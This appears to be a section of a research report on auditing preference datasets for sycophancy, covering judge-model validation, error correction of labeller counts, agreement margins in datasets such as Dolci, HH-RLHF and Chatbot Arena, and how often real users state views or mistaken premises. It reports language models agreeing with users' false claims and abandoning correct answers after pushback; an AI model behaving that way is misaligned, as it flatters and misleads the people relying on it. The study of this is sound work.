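Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested their grader twice. For the first test, three of them judged whether each of 299 responses contained inappropriate agreement, first independently and then after discussing their disagreements. The grader matched the majority on 275 responses (92.0%). It flagged all 131 responses that the majority considered inappropriate, so its 24 errors were all false alarms.

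The second test used 99 examples from a bank of 126 that experts had annotated. The other 27 were included in the grader's instructions as demonstrations. The grader matched the experts' yes-or-no judgement on 92 of the 99 examples (92.9%), and matched them on 88 when it also had to identify whether a response had agreed too readily, objected too readily or done neither.

These are good results for judging responses, but they do not show how well the grader finds cues in prompts. Both tests compare its verdicts on responses with human verdicts, and neither reports how many of the users' claims it found or how often it labelled their validity correctly.

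An auditor who reports a share from one judge model should expect another to give a noticeably different figure. Three models graded the same 14,201 pairs from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF under identical instructions, and they flagged inappropriate agreement in 42.1%, 32.2% and 30.6% of the responses. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect), ranged from 0.39 to 0.52 between any two judges.

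### Cues that judge models are likely to miss

Neither team reports how often its judge missed each kind of cue, but research on related tasks suggests that judges may miss false presuppositions. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) describes these as hard to identify reliably, even for models trained to do it, but the studies it cites are from 2023, and current models may do much better.

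*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) uses one prompt to have a model list everything a question presupposes, explicitly or implicitly, and another to have it judge each item true or false. This suits an audit because the labeller has to search for premises instead of reacting only to those that stand out. But every question presupposes something, as "When did the Berlin Wall fall?" presupposes that it fell. The labeller therefore has to check many true premises for each false one, and a weak fact-checker will reject some of the true ones. According to the paper's subtitle, weak verification makes models worse at answering questions in general. In an audit, it would also fill the slice for mistaken premises with ordinary questions.

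Labelling errors are also unlikely to be random. A labeller that makes the same factual mistake as a user will mark the user's premise as true, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that their graders may share other models' blind spots. The models that wrote the responses may make the same mistake too, so the labeller could miss the prompts on which both responses are wrong.

A judge's good record on a sycophancy benchmark is weak evidence that it can find mistaken premises in prompts. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) reproduces the judge prompt for one such benchmark, SYCON. The prompt includes the question, the false presupposition and the correct information, so the judge only has to decide whether the response challenged the error. An auditor's labeller has to find the error without being given the presupposition or the correction.

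Implied identities are also difficult to label because the hints can be spread across several messages. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses conversations of five exchanges in which each user message contains one hint, such as a food, a hobby or a cultural reference, and none names the group. A labeller that reads only the last message sees one of the five hints.

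People also disagree about what such hints reveal. For *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), human annotators confirmed only 60 of 140 candidate hints, and the researchers dropped race because no hint for it produced enough agreement. When people cannot agree on the right label, an auditor has no reliable standard for testing a model. The choice of hint can also change the result. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares first names, dialect, past dialogue and explicit descriptions, and finds that they lead to inconsistent conclusions. The safer main count includes only stated identities, with implied ones reported separately as a rough estimate. Neither count will include identities that reach an assistant through a stored profile unless the dataset includes the profile.

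### Correcting a small share

Suppose a labeller flags 5% of a dataset's 10,000 prompts as containing a mistaken premise. Its sensitivity, the proportion of real cases that it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the proportion of other prompts that it correctly leaves alone, is 97%. That sounds accurate, but the 3% rate of false alarms applies to nearly the whole dataset. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out how the observed share p depends on the true share θ:

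p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, θ = (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.77, or about 2.6%. Only about 260 prompts contain a mistaken premise. The labeller finds 208 of them and also flags 292 others, so 58% of the flagged prompts are false alarms.

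The formula corrects the estimated share of prompts with a mistaken premise, but it does not remove the false alarms from the 500 flagged prompts. An agreement gap calculated from those prompts would still mostly reflect prompts without a mistaken premise, which is the same dilution discussed in the previous section. With only 500 prompts, a person can read them all and remove the false alarms.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the two error rates from a calibration set, a sample of items with known true labels. When the cue is rare, the corrected share depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity. In the example, lowering the sensitivity from 80% to 70% would raise the corrected share from 2.6% to 3.0%, while lowering the specificity from 97% to 96% would reduce the share to 1.3%.

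An auditor who saw 9 false alarms among 300 neutral prompts would estimate the specificity at 97%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 94.4% to 98.4%. Even with the other figures fixed, the corrected share could range from zero to about 4.4%. With 90 false alarms among 3,000 neutral prompts, that range narrows to between 1.7% and 3.3%. Most of the human labelling should therefore go into neutral prompts, even though the audit is about the opinionated ones.

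A poor labeller can make the correction useless. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected estimate becomes unstable when the correction's denominator is small. With a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 75%, the denominator is 0.05 (0.30 + 0.75 − 1), so the correction multiplies any error in the observed share by 20.

The formula also gives a negative number whenever the observed share is below the false-alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers raise similar points, sets such results to zero. In an audit, such a zero would mean that the labeller is too imprecise to measure the share, not that the dataset has no such prompts. The same paper calculates its confidence intervals by redrawing both the reviewed papers and the judge's error rates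 10,000 times. An auditor could redraw conversations and the labeller's error rates in the same way, so that the interval reflects uncertainty in both.

If the labeller flags nothing, no correction can help. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports such a case from an audit of customer transaction agents, in which the judge caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. It also points out that the sensitivity and the share must use the same unit. An auditor who counts prompts needs the sensitivity per prompt, since a prompt with three mistaken claims gives the labeller three chances to notice one.

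### Testing the labeller on each corpus

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that an auditor can reuse error rates measured on one dataset for another only if the judge's error rates stay the same. This is doubtful for prompts. A labeller has few chances to raise a false alarm on short factual questions, but many more on fiction, role-play and pasted documents, which are full of opinions that do not belong to the user. Sensitivity will vary too, because a blunt "I think" is easier to spot than a buried premise.

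Labelling errors are most dangerous when the auditor compares two corpora. Suppose mistaken premises make up 2.6% of both, and the labeller's sensitivity is 80% on both, but its specificity is 97% on one and 99% on the other. It will flag 5.0% of the first and 3.1% of the second, so the auditor would see a difference in the prompt mix that doesn't exist.

Validating a judge separately on each dataset works only when each has enough labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimates a judge's error rates separately for each catalogue and uses them to correct the judge's results. The correction gave usable results for Amazon's product catalogue. For the MovieLens film catalogue, however, the judge's specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected shares were below zero.

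When cues are rare, an auditor has to label many prompts to find enough examples. In the example with a true share of 2.6%, a random sample of 1,000 prompts would contain only about 26 mistaken premises from which to estimate sensitivity. The auditor can find more by checking 200 flagged and 200 unflagged prompts, but then has to weight each prompt by the number it represents, which is 2.5 for a flagged prompt and 47.5 for an unflagged one. On average, about 83 of the flagged prompts and 1 of the unflagged ones would contain a mistaken premise. Without the weights, these counts give a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 63%, both badly wrong. The weighted sensitivity is about 81%, close to the true 80%, though it depends heavily on the single mistaken premise found among the unflagged prompts.

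Human labellers should not see the model's label before giving their own. The form used for *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed people the model judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls their answers towards the judge's. The same effect would make a model that labels prompts look more accurate than it is.

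## What published preference datasets contain

In Dolci-Instruct-DPO, the preference dataset behind OLMo 3, Blank and colleagues counted 33,123 prompts that reveal a view the user holds, or 12.8% of the 259,786 pairs. The prompts that test most directly for sycophancy are those in which the user's view is false, and the judge model applied that label to only 8,788 (3.4% of all pairs).

### Dolci-Instruct-DPO

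The judge scores each response's agreement from 0 to 1. The agreement gap in the table below is the mean score of the chosen responses minus the mean score of the rejected ones.

| User's view | Prompts | Share of dataset | Agreement gap | Mixed pairs | Agreeing response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 5,650 | 2.2% | +0.253 | 1,481 | 87.3% |
| Unverifiable | 5,616 | 2.2% | +0.026 | 822 | 49.6% |
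| False | 8,788 | 3.4% | −0.371 | 3,761 | 10.6% |
| No category reported | 13,069 | 5.0% | −0.076 | 3,831 | 34% |
| All prompts with a view | 33,123 | 12.8% | −0.081 | 9,895 | 34.3% |
| Whole dataset | 259,786 | 100% | −0.010 | 9,895 | 34.3% |

The three published categories (true, unverifiable and false views) add up to only 20,054. The row for the unexplained 13,069 was calculated here by subtracting that sum from the total. It is the largest group, and the agreeing response lost in about two thirds of its mixed pairs. That would fit a combination of true and false views, but the published figures are not enough to confirm it.

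Neutral prompts have a gap of exactly zero, so the dilution formula gives a gap for the whole dataset of G = 0.128 × (−0.081), or about −0.010. In Dolci, the chosen responses agree much more than the rejected ones with users who are right, and much less with users who are wrong. These two tendencies largely cancel, and an auditor who saw only G would conclude that agreement hardly matters in the dataset.

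The sign of the combined gap depends on the mix of prompts. The gaps of +0.253 for true views and −0.371 for false views would balance at about three true views for every two false ones. With a higher proportion of true views, the combined gap would be positive, and Dolci would seem to favour agreement even though the gap within each slice was unchanged. The sign of the combined gap is therefore poor evidence of whether a dataset encourages sycophancy, since a positive gap may mean only that most of the users were right.

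Prompts that state a false view are the best test for sycophancy. When one response in a pair endorsed the false view and the other resisted it, the endorsing response won only 10.6% of the time in Dolci. These pairs are a small share of the dataset, but there are 3,761 of them, enough to give a 95% interval of 9.7% to 11.6% and to show that Dolci's opinionated prompts favor resisting false views over agreeing with them.

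This result is weak evidence about human annotators, however, because no person made these judgements. For 125,000 of the pairs, the developers presumed that the larger model's response was better. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse responses from those of 23 open models. Stronger models make fewer factual mistakes, so they will more often confirm a true belief and correct a false one. The pairs may reflect only this difference in knowledge, rather than any attitude to agreement. The pattern also did not protect the trained model, since OLMo 3 became more likely to abandon correct answers under pressure after training on Dolci.

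The labelling method may also exaggerate the contrast between true and false views, because the judge saw both responses when it decided whether the user was right. When a claim was hard to check, the judge may have relied on the more convincing response, which was usually the chosen one. It would then have labelled the claim false if that response corrected the user and true if it agreed. Chosen responses would therefore appear to agree with true views and correct false ones, whether or not the labels were right. This is unlikely to explain a contrast as large as 87.3% against 10.6%, because many claims are easy to check.

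Mixed pairs exclude comparisons between a response that agrees with the user and one that stays neutral. The paper reports agreement in 5.93% of all chosen responses and 6.41% of all rejected ones. If agreement here also means a score of at least 0.75, as it does in mixed pairs, the agreeing response must have won about 1,900 more of these agree-or-neutral comparisons than it lost. Many of the users in these comparisons were probably right. But responses often answer a mistaken user without accepting or correcting the premise, and the published table doesn't show whether these neutral responses lose to ones that accept the mistake.

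Dolci contains almost no user pushback. Only 4% of its examples have more than one turn, and the developers generated these using two methods they call "synthetic context" and "self-talk". The keyword search found 11 factual corrections, or 0.004% of the dataset. Researchers can therefore use Dolci to study how its pairs treat users who begin with a false belief, but not users who dispute a correct answer.

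### Three datasets judged by people

Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied three datasets with human judgements. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each and kept those in which the user made at least one claim.

| | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with a claim | 12,759 | 18,064 | 10,964 |
| Minimum share of the sample | 25.5% | 36.1% | 21.9% |
| Mean number of claims per example | 2.52 | 2.27 | 2.07 |
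| Examples with factual claims | 86.4% | 91.7% | 59.4% |
| Examples about the user's actions or work | 63.9% | 47.9% | 69.4% |
| Examples about moral or interpersonal matters | 18.1% | 12.6% | 30.2% |
| Examples about the user's beliefs about themselves | 9.8% | 13.3% | 37.0% |
| Examples about the nature of the AI | 8.9% | 6.2% | 2.8% |

The shares in the second row are minimums because the paper gives only an upper limit on the sample size. If a sample contained fewer than 50,000 examples, the true share is higher. The shares also can't be compared with the 12.8% for Dolci, because the two labelling schemes count different things.

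The later figures for these datasets cover only examples with a claim, so neutral prompts do not dilute them. The measure is a win–loss margin, which is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response is more agreeable than its rival, minus the share in which it is less agreeable. The figures exclude four HH-RLHF examples that lacked usable labels. Community Alignment's annotators choose one response out of four, so the researchers compared the chosen response with each of the other three.

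| | Comparisons | Preferred more agreeable | Tie | Preferred less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

HH-RLHF has the largest margin, but it exceeds Chatbot Arena's only because HH-RLHF has fewer ties. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won 59% of comparisons in both datasets. In Community Alignment, it won about 52% of comparisons excluding ties, so ties explain only part of that dataset's small margin.

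Bhattacharjee and colleagues also report that the chosen response in Community Alignment was the single most agreeable of the four in only 5.3% of cases. This is limited reassurance, because random choice could produce the same figure. If one response stood out as the most agreeable in 21% of cases, an annotator choosing at random would pick it a quarter of the time, or in about 5.3% of all cases.

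Annotators can produce a positive margin without preferring agreement. The seven-step scale ranks a clarifying question below a neutral answer, so annotators who dislike being asked questions will appear to like agreement. Movva and colleagues found that in HH-RLHF, giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question raised a response's win rate by 7%, and expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered it by 14%. Some of the 10.6 points may therefore reflect impatience with evasive answers.

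A stricter measure counts only inappropriate agreement. In Chatbot Arena, only the preferred response agreed inappropriately in 10.9% of comparisons, and only the rejected one did in 8.8%. The difference is 2.0 points after rounding, compared with 2.3 in HH-RLHF and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena voters reacted more strongly to inappropriate objections, which appeared only in the rejected response in 6.3% of comparisons and only in the preferred one in 2.2%. When only one response objected inappropriately, voters chose the other about three quarters of the time. This preference is healthy, but it also makes the preferred responses look more agreeable on average.

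The direction of the overall margins does not depend on the judge model. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro also produced positive margins for all three datasets, between 7.1 and 10.2 points for HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and between 1.5 and 3.4 for Community Alignment. The judges were much less consistent on individual pairs, where any two of them agreed on which response was more validating, or that the responses tied, only 54% to 61% of the time. This level of disagreement is tolerable when averaging over thousands of pairs, but it seriously weakens results from a slice of a hundred.

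### Where agreement wins

The slices show whether annotators reward agreement in places where it is unjustified. These are some of the margins that Bhattacharjee and colleagues report, in percentage points:

| Slice | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Valid, user's actions or work | +11.5 | +15.1 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
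| Contested, nature of the AI | +12.1 | +11.1 | −3.2 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |
| Unsupported, user's beliefs about themselves | too few pairs | too few pairs | −7.7 |
| Valid, user closed to disagreement | +21.8 | +19.3 | +8.6 |
| Invalid, user open to disagreement | −3.5 | +6.7 | +4.1 |

In all three datasets, annotators preferred agreement when the user's claims were valid. HH-RLHF has a larger share of valid claims than Chatbot Arena, which helps explain why its overall margin is positive. This larger share may also have contributed to the effect of agreement in Sharma and colleagues' regression on HH-RLHF, although that regression included truthfulness as a separate feature.

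The margin of +23.4 in Chatbot Arena is the clearest sign of a preference for unjustified agreement. It is almost three times the dataset's overall margin, and an auditor who looked only at the overall margin would miss it. We know from the table only that each cell has more than 100 pairs. If this cell had just over 100 and half of them were ties, the margin of error would be about 13 points, so +23.4 would still be distinguishable from zero. If the cells for HH-RLHF (+3.4) and Community Alignment (−2.3) were equally small, their true margins could easily be zero.

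The "invalid moral" slice may include examples whose moral claims are valid. Each example takes the worst validity label among its claims, while its content labels cover all of them. If a Chatbot Arena user complains about a sister and also gets a date wrong, the example could be classified as "invalid moral" because of the date. This may happen often, since examples contain an average of 2.5 claims. The figure shows that voters like agreeable responses in conversations that touch on moral matters and contain an error, but not that they like having a moral error endorsed.

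Voters in Chatbot Arena slightly favored the less agreeable response when users had made an invalid claim but invited criticism, with a margin of −3.5. This slice probably covers very different subjects from the moral one. Still, the result is another reason for an audit to label how open users are to disagreement.

The smallest slice covers users' unsupported beliefs about themselves, such as that they have a gift for picking stocks (an invented example). Flattery is a particular danger here. Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF together have about 3,650 examples in which users express some belief about themselves, but neither dataset has more than 100 comparisons in this slice. The worst-label rule may be partly responsible, since an example that also contains a plainly false claim would presumably count as invalid instead. These samples are too small to show whether either dataset's annotators reward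 unfounded self-confidence, and a pooled margin hides that gap.

Of the three datasets, only Community Alignment has a result for this slice, and its margin of −7.7 is encouraging. But each conversation in the dataset supplies three comparisons, so a cell with just over 100 comparisons may come from as few as 34 conversations. The three comparisons share the same chosen response and the same annotator, so they are far less informative than three separate judgements.

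The conversations from annotators in the United States, which the paper reports in more detail, show the same difficulty. When these conversations contained factual content and an invalid claim, the margin was +10.1 across 375 comparisons. These comparisons come from about 125 conversations, and with 125 independent judgements the interval would run from roughly −2 to +22, which includes zero. The preference for agreement would be clear if all 375 comparisons were independent. The same annotators apparently disliked agreement with contested beliefs about oneself, where the margin was −14.2 across 267 comparisons from 89 conversations. An audit would therefore not find a single attitude to agreement, even within one country and one dataset.

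These counts at least indicate how common errors are among such claims. About 14% of the American conversations with factual content had an invalid claim, a larger share had a contested one, and nearly a third had only valid claims.

### PRISM and UltraFeedback

For PRISM and UltraFeedback, two other widely used preference datasets, the closest counts at hand are of requests for personal advice, not opinionated prompts. *ELEPHANT* (2025), which studies excessive validation of users in social situations, identified 946 such requests in PRISM, 99 in UltraFeedback and 359 in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. A request for advice can reveal the user's view, as in "My boss is a bully, so how do I get back at him?", or be neutral, as in "How should I ask for a raise?", so these numbers don't measure how many prompts contain stances or mistaken premises.

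Across the three collections, the preferred responses contained significantly more emotional validation and more indirect language than the dispreferred ones. *ELEPHANT* found no significant difference between the two in how far they accepted the user's framing of the problem, which is the measure closest to agreement with a mistaken premise. Since advice requests often contain a framing worth questioning, this is mild evidence against the worry. The evidence is only mild because the test pooled the collections and two thirds of the requests came from PRISM, so the 99 requests from UltraFeedback could have shown a quite different pattern without changing the pooled result much.

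Tone is easier to measure but less relevant to sycophancy. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that preferred responses were more positive in sentiment than the others in both datasets, with the larger difference in PRISM. They were also closer in meaning to the prompt. But a response will resemble the prompt whether it repeats a user's false belief or carefully corrects it, and a correction can also be positive in tone. Neither measure can replace labels for what the user believes and whether the response endorses it.

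A developer who uses HelpSteer or a newer dataset should count its opinionated prompts directly. The shares from Dolci or Chatbot Arena may not apply, because the datasets have different prompt writers.

### How collection shapes the mix

For HH-RLHF, crowd-workers played the part of users and chose the more helpful response as if the request were their own. The claims in the dataset are overwhelmingly about matters of fact, and relatively many are valid. This is plausibly because a paid worker inventing a request has no belief to defend, and can think of a question about history more easily than a convincing mistake about it.

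Chatbot Arena users ask their own questions and vote on the answers. The dataset contains more invalid claims than HH-RLHF and has the largest share of users who are closed to disagreement among the three datasets. An assistant is most likely to agree with users under these conditions, so Chatbot Arena offers a better test of sycophancy. Movva and colleagues found that a refusal lowered a response's win rate in Chatbot Arena by 31%, the largest effect of any feature in the dataset. Voters evidently judge responses partly by whether they get what they asked for.

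Bhattacharjee and colleagues report a contrast that they do not explain. In Chatbot Arena, the margin for agreeable responses rose from 7.8 points when little was at stake to 16.3 when wrongly agreeing could cause serious harm. In HH-RLHF, it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. This may also be because crowd-workers are only playing a user. With no personal involvement, they may notice the danger in a bad plan, while people attached to their own plan want to hear that it will work. The prompts differ too much between the datasets to establish this, but if it is right, hired annotators will underestimate the appeal of sycophancy in the situations where it does the most harm.

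Community Alignment has far more claims about moral questions and about the users themselves than HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena, because its users were instructed to hold conversations about values. The instruction did not necessarily increase the share of prompts that contain a claim. That share is at least 21.9%, the lowest minimum of the three datasets, though the sample sizes are too uncertain for a firm ranking. People can pursue their values without stating them, for instance by asking for holiday ideas and then choosing the cheapest. Many of the features that Movva and colleagues found in Community Alignment concern such recommendations, including whether a response suggests sustainable options or lesser-known places.

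PRISM encouraged annotators to raise contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. They disliked responses that asserted definite opinions (−8%) and disliked refusals to express any opinion even more (−14%). Annotators who favour balance in this way may be hard to flatter.

Developers who use synthetic data control the prompt mix, but they have to think of every kind of prompt they want, including the pushback that real users give without being asked. The 10,000 multi-turn conversations generated for Dolci contain almost no disputes over facts because they served other purposes. The same method could have produced such disputes, since a developer who wanted a thousand of them could have a model write them.

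Combining preference datasets does not necessarily fill their gaps, and it can hide disagreements between them. Movva and colleagues point out that developers commonly mix datasets whose annotators want opposite things. For instance, in a mixture with equal numbers of invalid moral examples from Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, the margins of +23.4 and −2.3 would average about +10.6, which describes neither group of annotators.

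None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the prompts. Chatbot Arena usually pairs responses from two different models, while the four responses in Community Alignment come from a single model, which probably explains many of its ties. Chatbot Arena's judges vote on answers to their own questions, while Community Alignment's are annotators in five countries taking part in a study of values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore treat the measured preference as a product of the whole procedure, not of the response pairs alone. To separate the causes, researchers could ask Community Alignment's annotators to judge a sample of Chatbot Arena's pairs. If the preference for agreeing with mistaken users disappeared, the voters would be the cause, and if it remained, the cause would be the prompts or the responses.

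## How often real users state a view, an identity or a mistaken premise

A shortage of opinionated prompts in a preference dataset matters mainly if real users often write such prompts. No published study appears to count every kind of user cue in people's conversations with a released assistant. Several studies have measured something close to one of these cues, and they suggest that users often state values and personal details. Estimates of how often users state mistaken premises or push back vary much more, and none covers all of an assistant's conversations.

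### Stated views

Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to counting stated views. The researchers took a random sample of 700,000 conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai in February 2025. They used Clio (Tamkin and colleagues, 2024), a framework in which language models read the conversations so that no person has to. Clio normally groups conversations by topic, which doesn't show whether a user stated a view, so the researchers added their own prompts.

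One prompt kept only the 308,210 conversations, 44.0% of the original sample, in which the assistant's answer depended more on interpretation than on facts. Another listed the values that users had stated outright, such as "family bonds" for someone who wants a reunion to bring relatives closer. At least one such value appeared in 45.1% of the remaining conversations, about 139,000, or 20% of the original sample.

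The most common values were authenticity, efficiency and clarity, which are usually preferences about how to do a task rather than views that an assistant could wrongly endorse. The count also leaves out some of the prompts that matter most to an auditor. For instance, the filter would probably have removed the question about antibiotics for a cold because it has a factual answer. The true share of opinionated prompts could be above or below 20%.

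OpenAI's study of its own traffic, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, sorts messages by whether the user is asking for information or advice, having a task done, or expressing something. About half of the queries ask for information or advice, according to *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*. OpenAI published only summary statistics, so outsiders can't count the messages that contain an opinion.

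Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) applied this scheme to conversations they could read, in a separate study with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT*. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. GPT-5-mini labelled each user message, and each conversation took the label that most of its messages had. By early 2026, when the data ended, users were mainly expressing emotions, making statements or sharing reflections in roughly a fifth of conversations in every country.

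This fifth is not a count of opinionated prompts either, because a user who calls homework useless and asks what the research says would probably count as asking, while casual greetings often count as expressing. One of the researchers read 100 expressive conversations from each country and found that nearly all included a request, and that what the user disclosed was part of it. For example, a user described a long-distance relationship at length and then asked whether the age gap was acceptable in India. Someone who asks in this way may well be hoping for a particular answer. Because only one person read the conversations, the exercise shows what such prompts look like but not how common they are.

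Expressive use has also grown. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared the first and last three active months of 449 long-term users, typically 20 months apart, and found that the expressive share of their conversations had risen by 13.7 percentage points. The share rose for 81% of these users, so an influx of new users cannot explain the trend. ChatGPT changed over the same period, and the data cannot separate the effect of those changes from that of users' growing familiarity with it. An auditor who relies on chat logs from 2023 may underestimate how much users now say about themselves.

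### Identities and personal details

Two other papers use the same donated histories, so they add detail but not independent confirmation. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, to look for personal information in 1,242,109 user messages and found it in 34.5% of them. The median user disclosed something within the first 14% of their history. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) used the same model to look for personal health data and found it in 21.31% of 179,057 conversations.

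Personal information is a much wider category than a user cue. In two invented prompts, "I'm 45 and my knee hurts on the stairs" contains personal information but little for the assistant to agree with, while "I'm 45 and far too fit to need a scan" includes a self-assessment that the assistant might wrongly endorse. The share of messages that state an identity relevant to the request is probably far below 34.5%.

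The two percentages also have different units. The donated conversations contain about six user messages each, so the share of conversations with some personal information may be well above the share of messages with any.

Users also reveal identities without stating them. Zaman and Garimella removed the messages that Llama had flagged as explicit self-descriptions, then had Llama infer each user's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. They scored the guesses with a weighted F1, which combines how often Llama is right when it assigns users to a group with how many of the group's members it identifies (1 is perfect). Llama scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Most of the information about country and gender was in the first 5% of a user's history.

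The guesses relied heavily on stereotypes. Llama tended to guess that users who asked technical questions were men and that users who wrote fluent English were American. It classified half of the women as men and about half of the Pakistani users as people from other countries, often the United States or Britain. An assistant that adapts its views to an inferred identity could therefore adapt them to the wrong one. These results are another reason to leave implied identities out of the main count, since nearly every long history would count as implying one.

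### Mistaken premises

*CREPE* (2022) provides the most direct count of mistaken premises. It examined questions from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum and found false presuppositions in more than 25% of them. One asker, for example, assumed that power plants store electric current. But the paper notes that Xu and colleagues had put the share at 10% for questions from the same forum, so the estimate can evidently vary this much with the choice of definition and sample.

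Neither rate necessarily applies to chatbots. People come to this forum with things that puzzle them, often because they believe something false, while chatbot users also want translations, recipes and working code. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* argues that many benchmarks contain a larger share of false presuppositions than real use does, and that most real questions rest on true ones. Either forum estimate is compatible with the claim about real questions, because even at 25%, three in four questions would have no false presupposition.

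If half of all ChatGPT queries ask for information or advice, and these contain false presuppositions as often as the forum's questions do, a rough estimate is that 5% to 13% of all queries contain one. The true figure could be lower, because the forum attracts puzzled people. It could also be higher, because requests to carry out a task can rest on a mistake too, such as a request for a letter to a landlord citing a law that doesn't exist.

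Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, used Gemini 1.5 Pro to find about 11,000 health conversations in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public collections of roughly a million real chatbot conversations each. They looked for leading questions about treatment, such as "Will this drug work for my condition?" rather than "What would be the best drug for my condition?" Leading questions made up about 23% of the messages that asked about treatment, and they appeared in about 33% of the conversations in which a user asked about treatment.

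A leading question is harmless if the treatment is a good one. Two clinicians reviewed the same 75 leading questions to see how often the treatment was inappropriate. One judged 26 of the treatments inappropriate and the other 28, but they agreed on only 18. The share of inappropriate treatments is 24% if both clinicians have to object and 48% if one objection is enough. Since 23% of treatment messages contain a leading question, this suggests that about 6% to 11% of treatment messages contain a leading question about an inappropriate treatment.

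This range is rough because the sample is small and, in a separate check of 100 messages, 12% of the labels for leading questions were wrong. Some of the users may also have had no mistaken belief. Someone who asks whether a herb cures migraine may just want to know, but asking what dose to take assumes that it works. Paruchuri and colleagues found questions about doses among the inappropriate ones, so mistaken premises like the one about antibiotics occur in real conversations. How often they occur in other fields, such as law or personal finance, is unknown.

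### Requests for advice and pushback

Users also often reveal what they want to hear when they ask for advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) began with a random sample of a million claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026, which filtering for unique users reduced to about 639,000. A classifier identified roughly 6% of these as requests for personal guidance, in which people ask what they should do. Health and careers each accounted for about a quarter of the requests, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%.

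Anthropic's definition is narrow because it excludes requests for information and for opinions about things in general. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella report a far larger share of personal conversations, between 55% and 64% depending on the country, but they count everything that is neither work nor coursework, including a request to translate a message to a cousin. An auditor who used the narrow category to find opinionated prompts would miss many of them, while neutral requests would far outnumber them in the broad category.

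The Anthropic study also provides the best recent figures for pushback. Users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships and in an average of 15% in other areas of guidance, so the overall rate for guidance must be around 16%. Guidance makes up only 6% of conversations, so these disputes occur in about 1% of the whole sample. The study gives no rate for the other 94%, where users may well dispute a line of code or the answer to a homework problem.

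Pushback deserves attention even if it is uncommon. A classifier flagged sycophantic behaviour in 18% of guidance conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Pushback may not explain the whole difference, since people may argue most about the emotional, one-sided stories that already make an assistant likely to agree. But the difference is consistent with experiments in which models abandoned correct answers after a user disputed them.

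Paruchuri and colleagues found much less resistance, with disagreement or negative emotion in only 1.99% of their health conversations. This is partly because 55% of the conversations had a single user message, which left no room for pushback. But even if all the negative interactions occurred in the longer conversations, the rate there would be only 4.4%. The subject probably matters too, because someone asking what a vasectomy is has less reason to argue than someone who has just been told their texts sound clingy. The two teams also used different classifiers and definitions, so the figures can't show whether pushback has become more common since the older logs.

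### Who is missing from the counts

Each collection of conversations leaves out some users or some of what they wrote:

| Conversations | Who wrote the prompts | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | people who received free access to GPT models in exchange for their logs | people unwilling to share their logs, and matters that users kept back because others could read them |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | people comparing models | much everyday use, and many longer conversations |
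| Health conversations of Paruchuri and colleagues | users of WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M | conversations in other languages or with toxic content |
| Claude.ai sample of Huang and colleagues | free and Pro users during eight days | business accounts, software that calls the model directly, and values found in only a few conversations |
| Guidance study by Anthropic | claude.ai users, each counted once | software that calls the model directly, and further conversations by the same user |
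| Donated ChatGPT histories | paid online workers in four countries, two thirds of them men | most salaried office workers, people who reach AI through WhatsApp or a search engine, and names and contact details |

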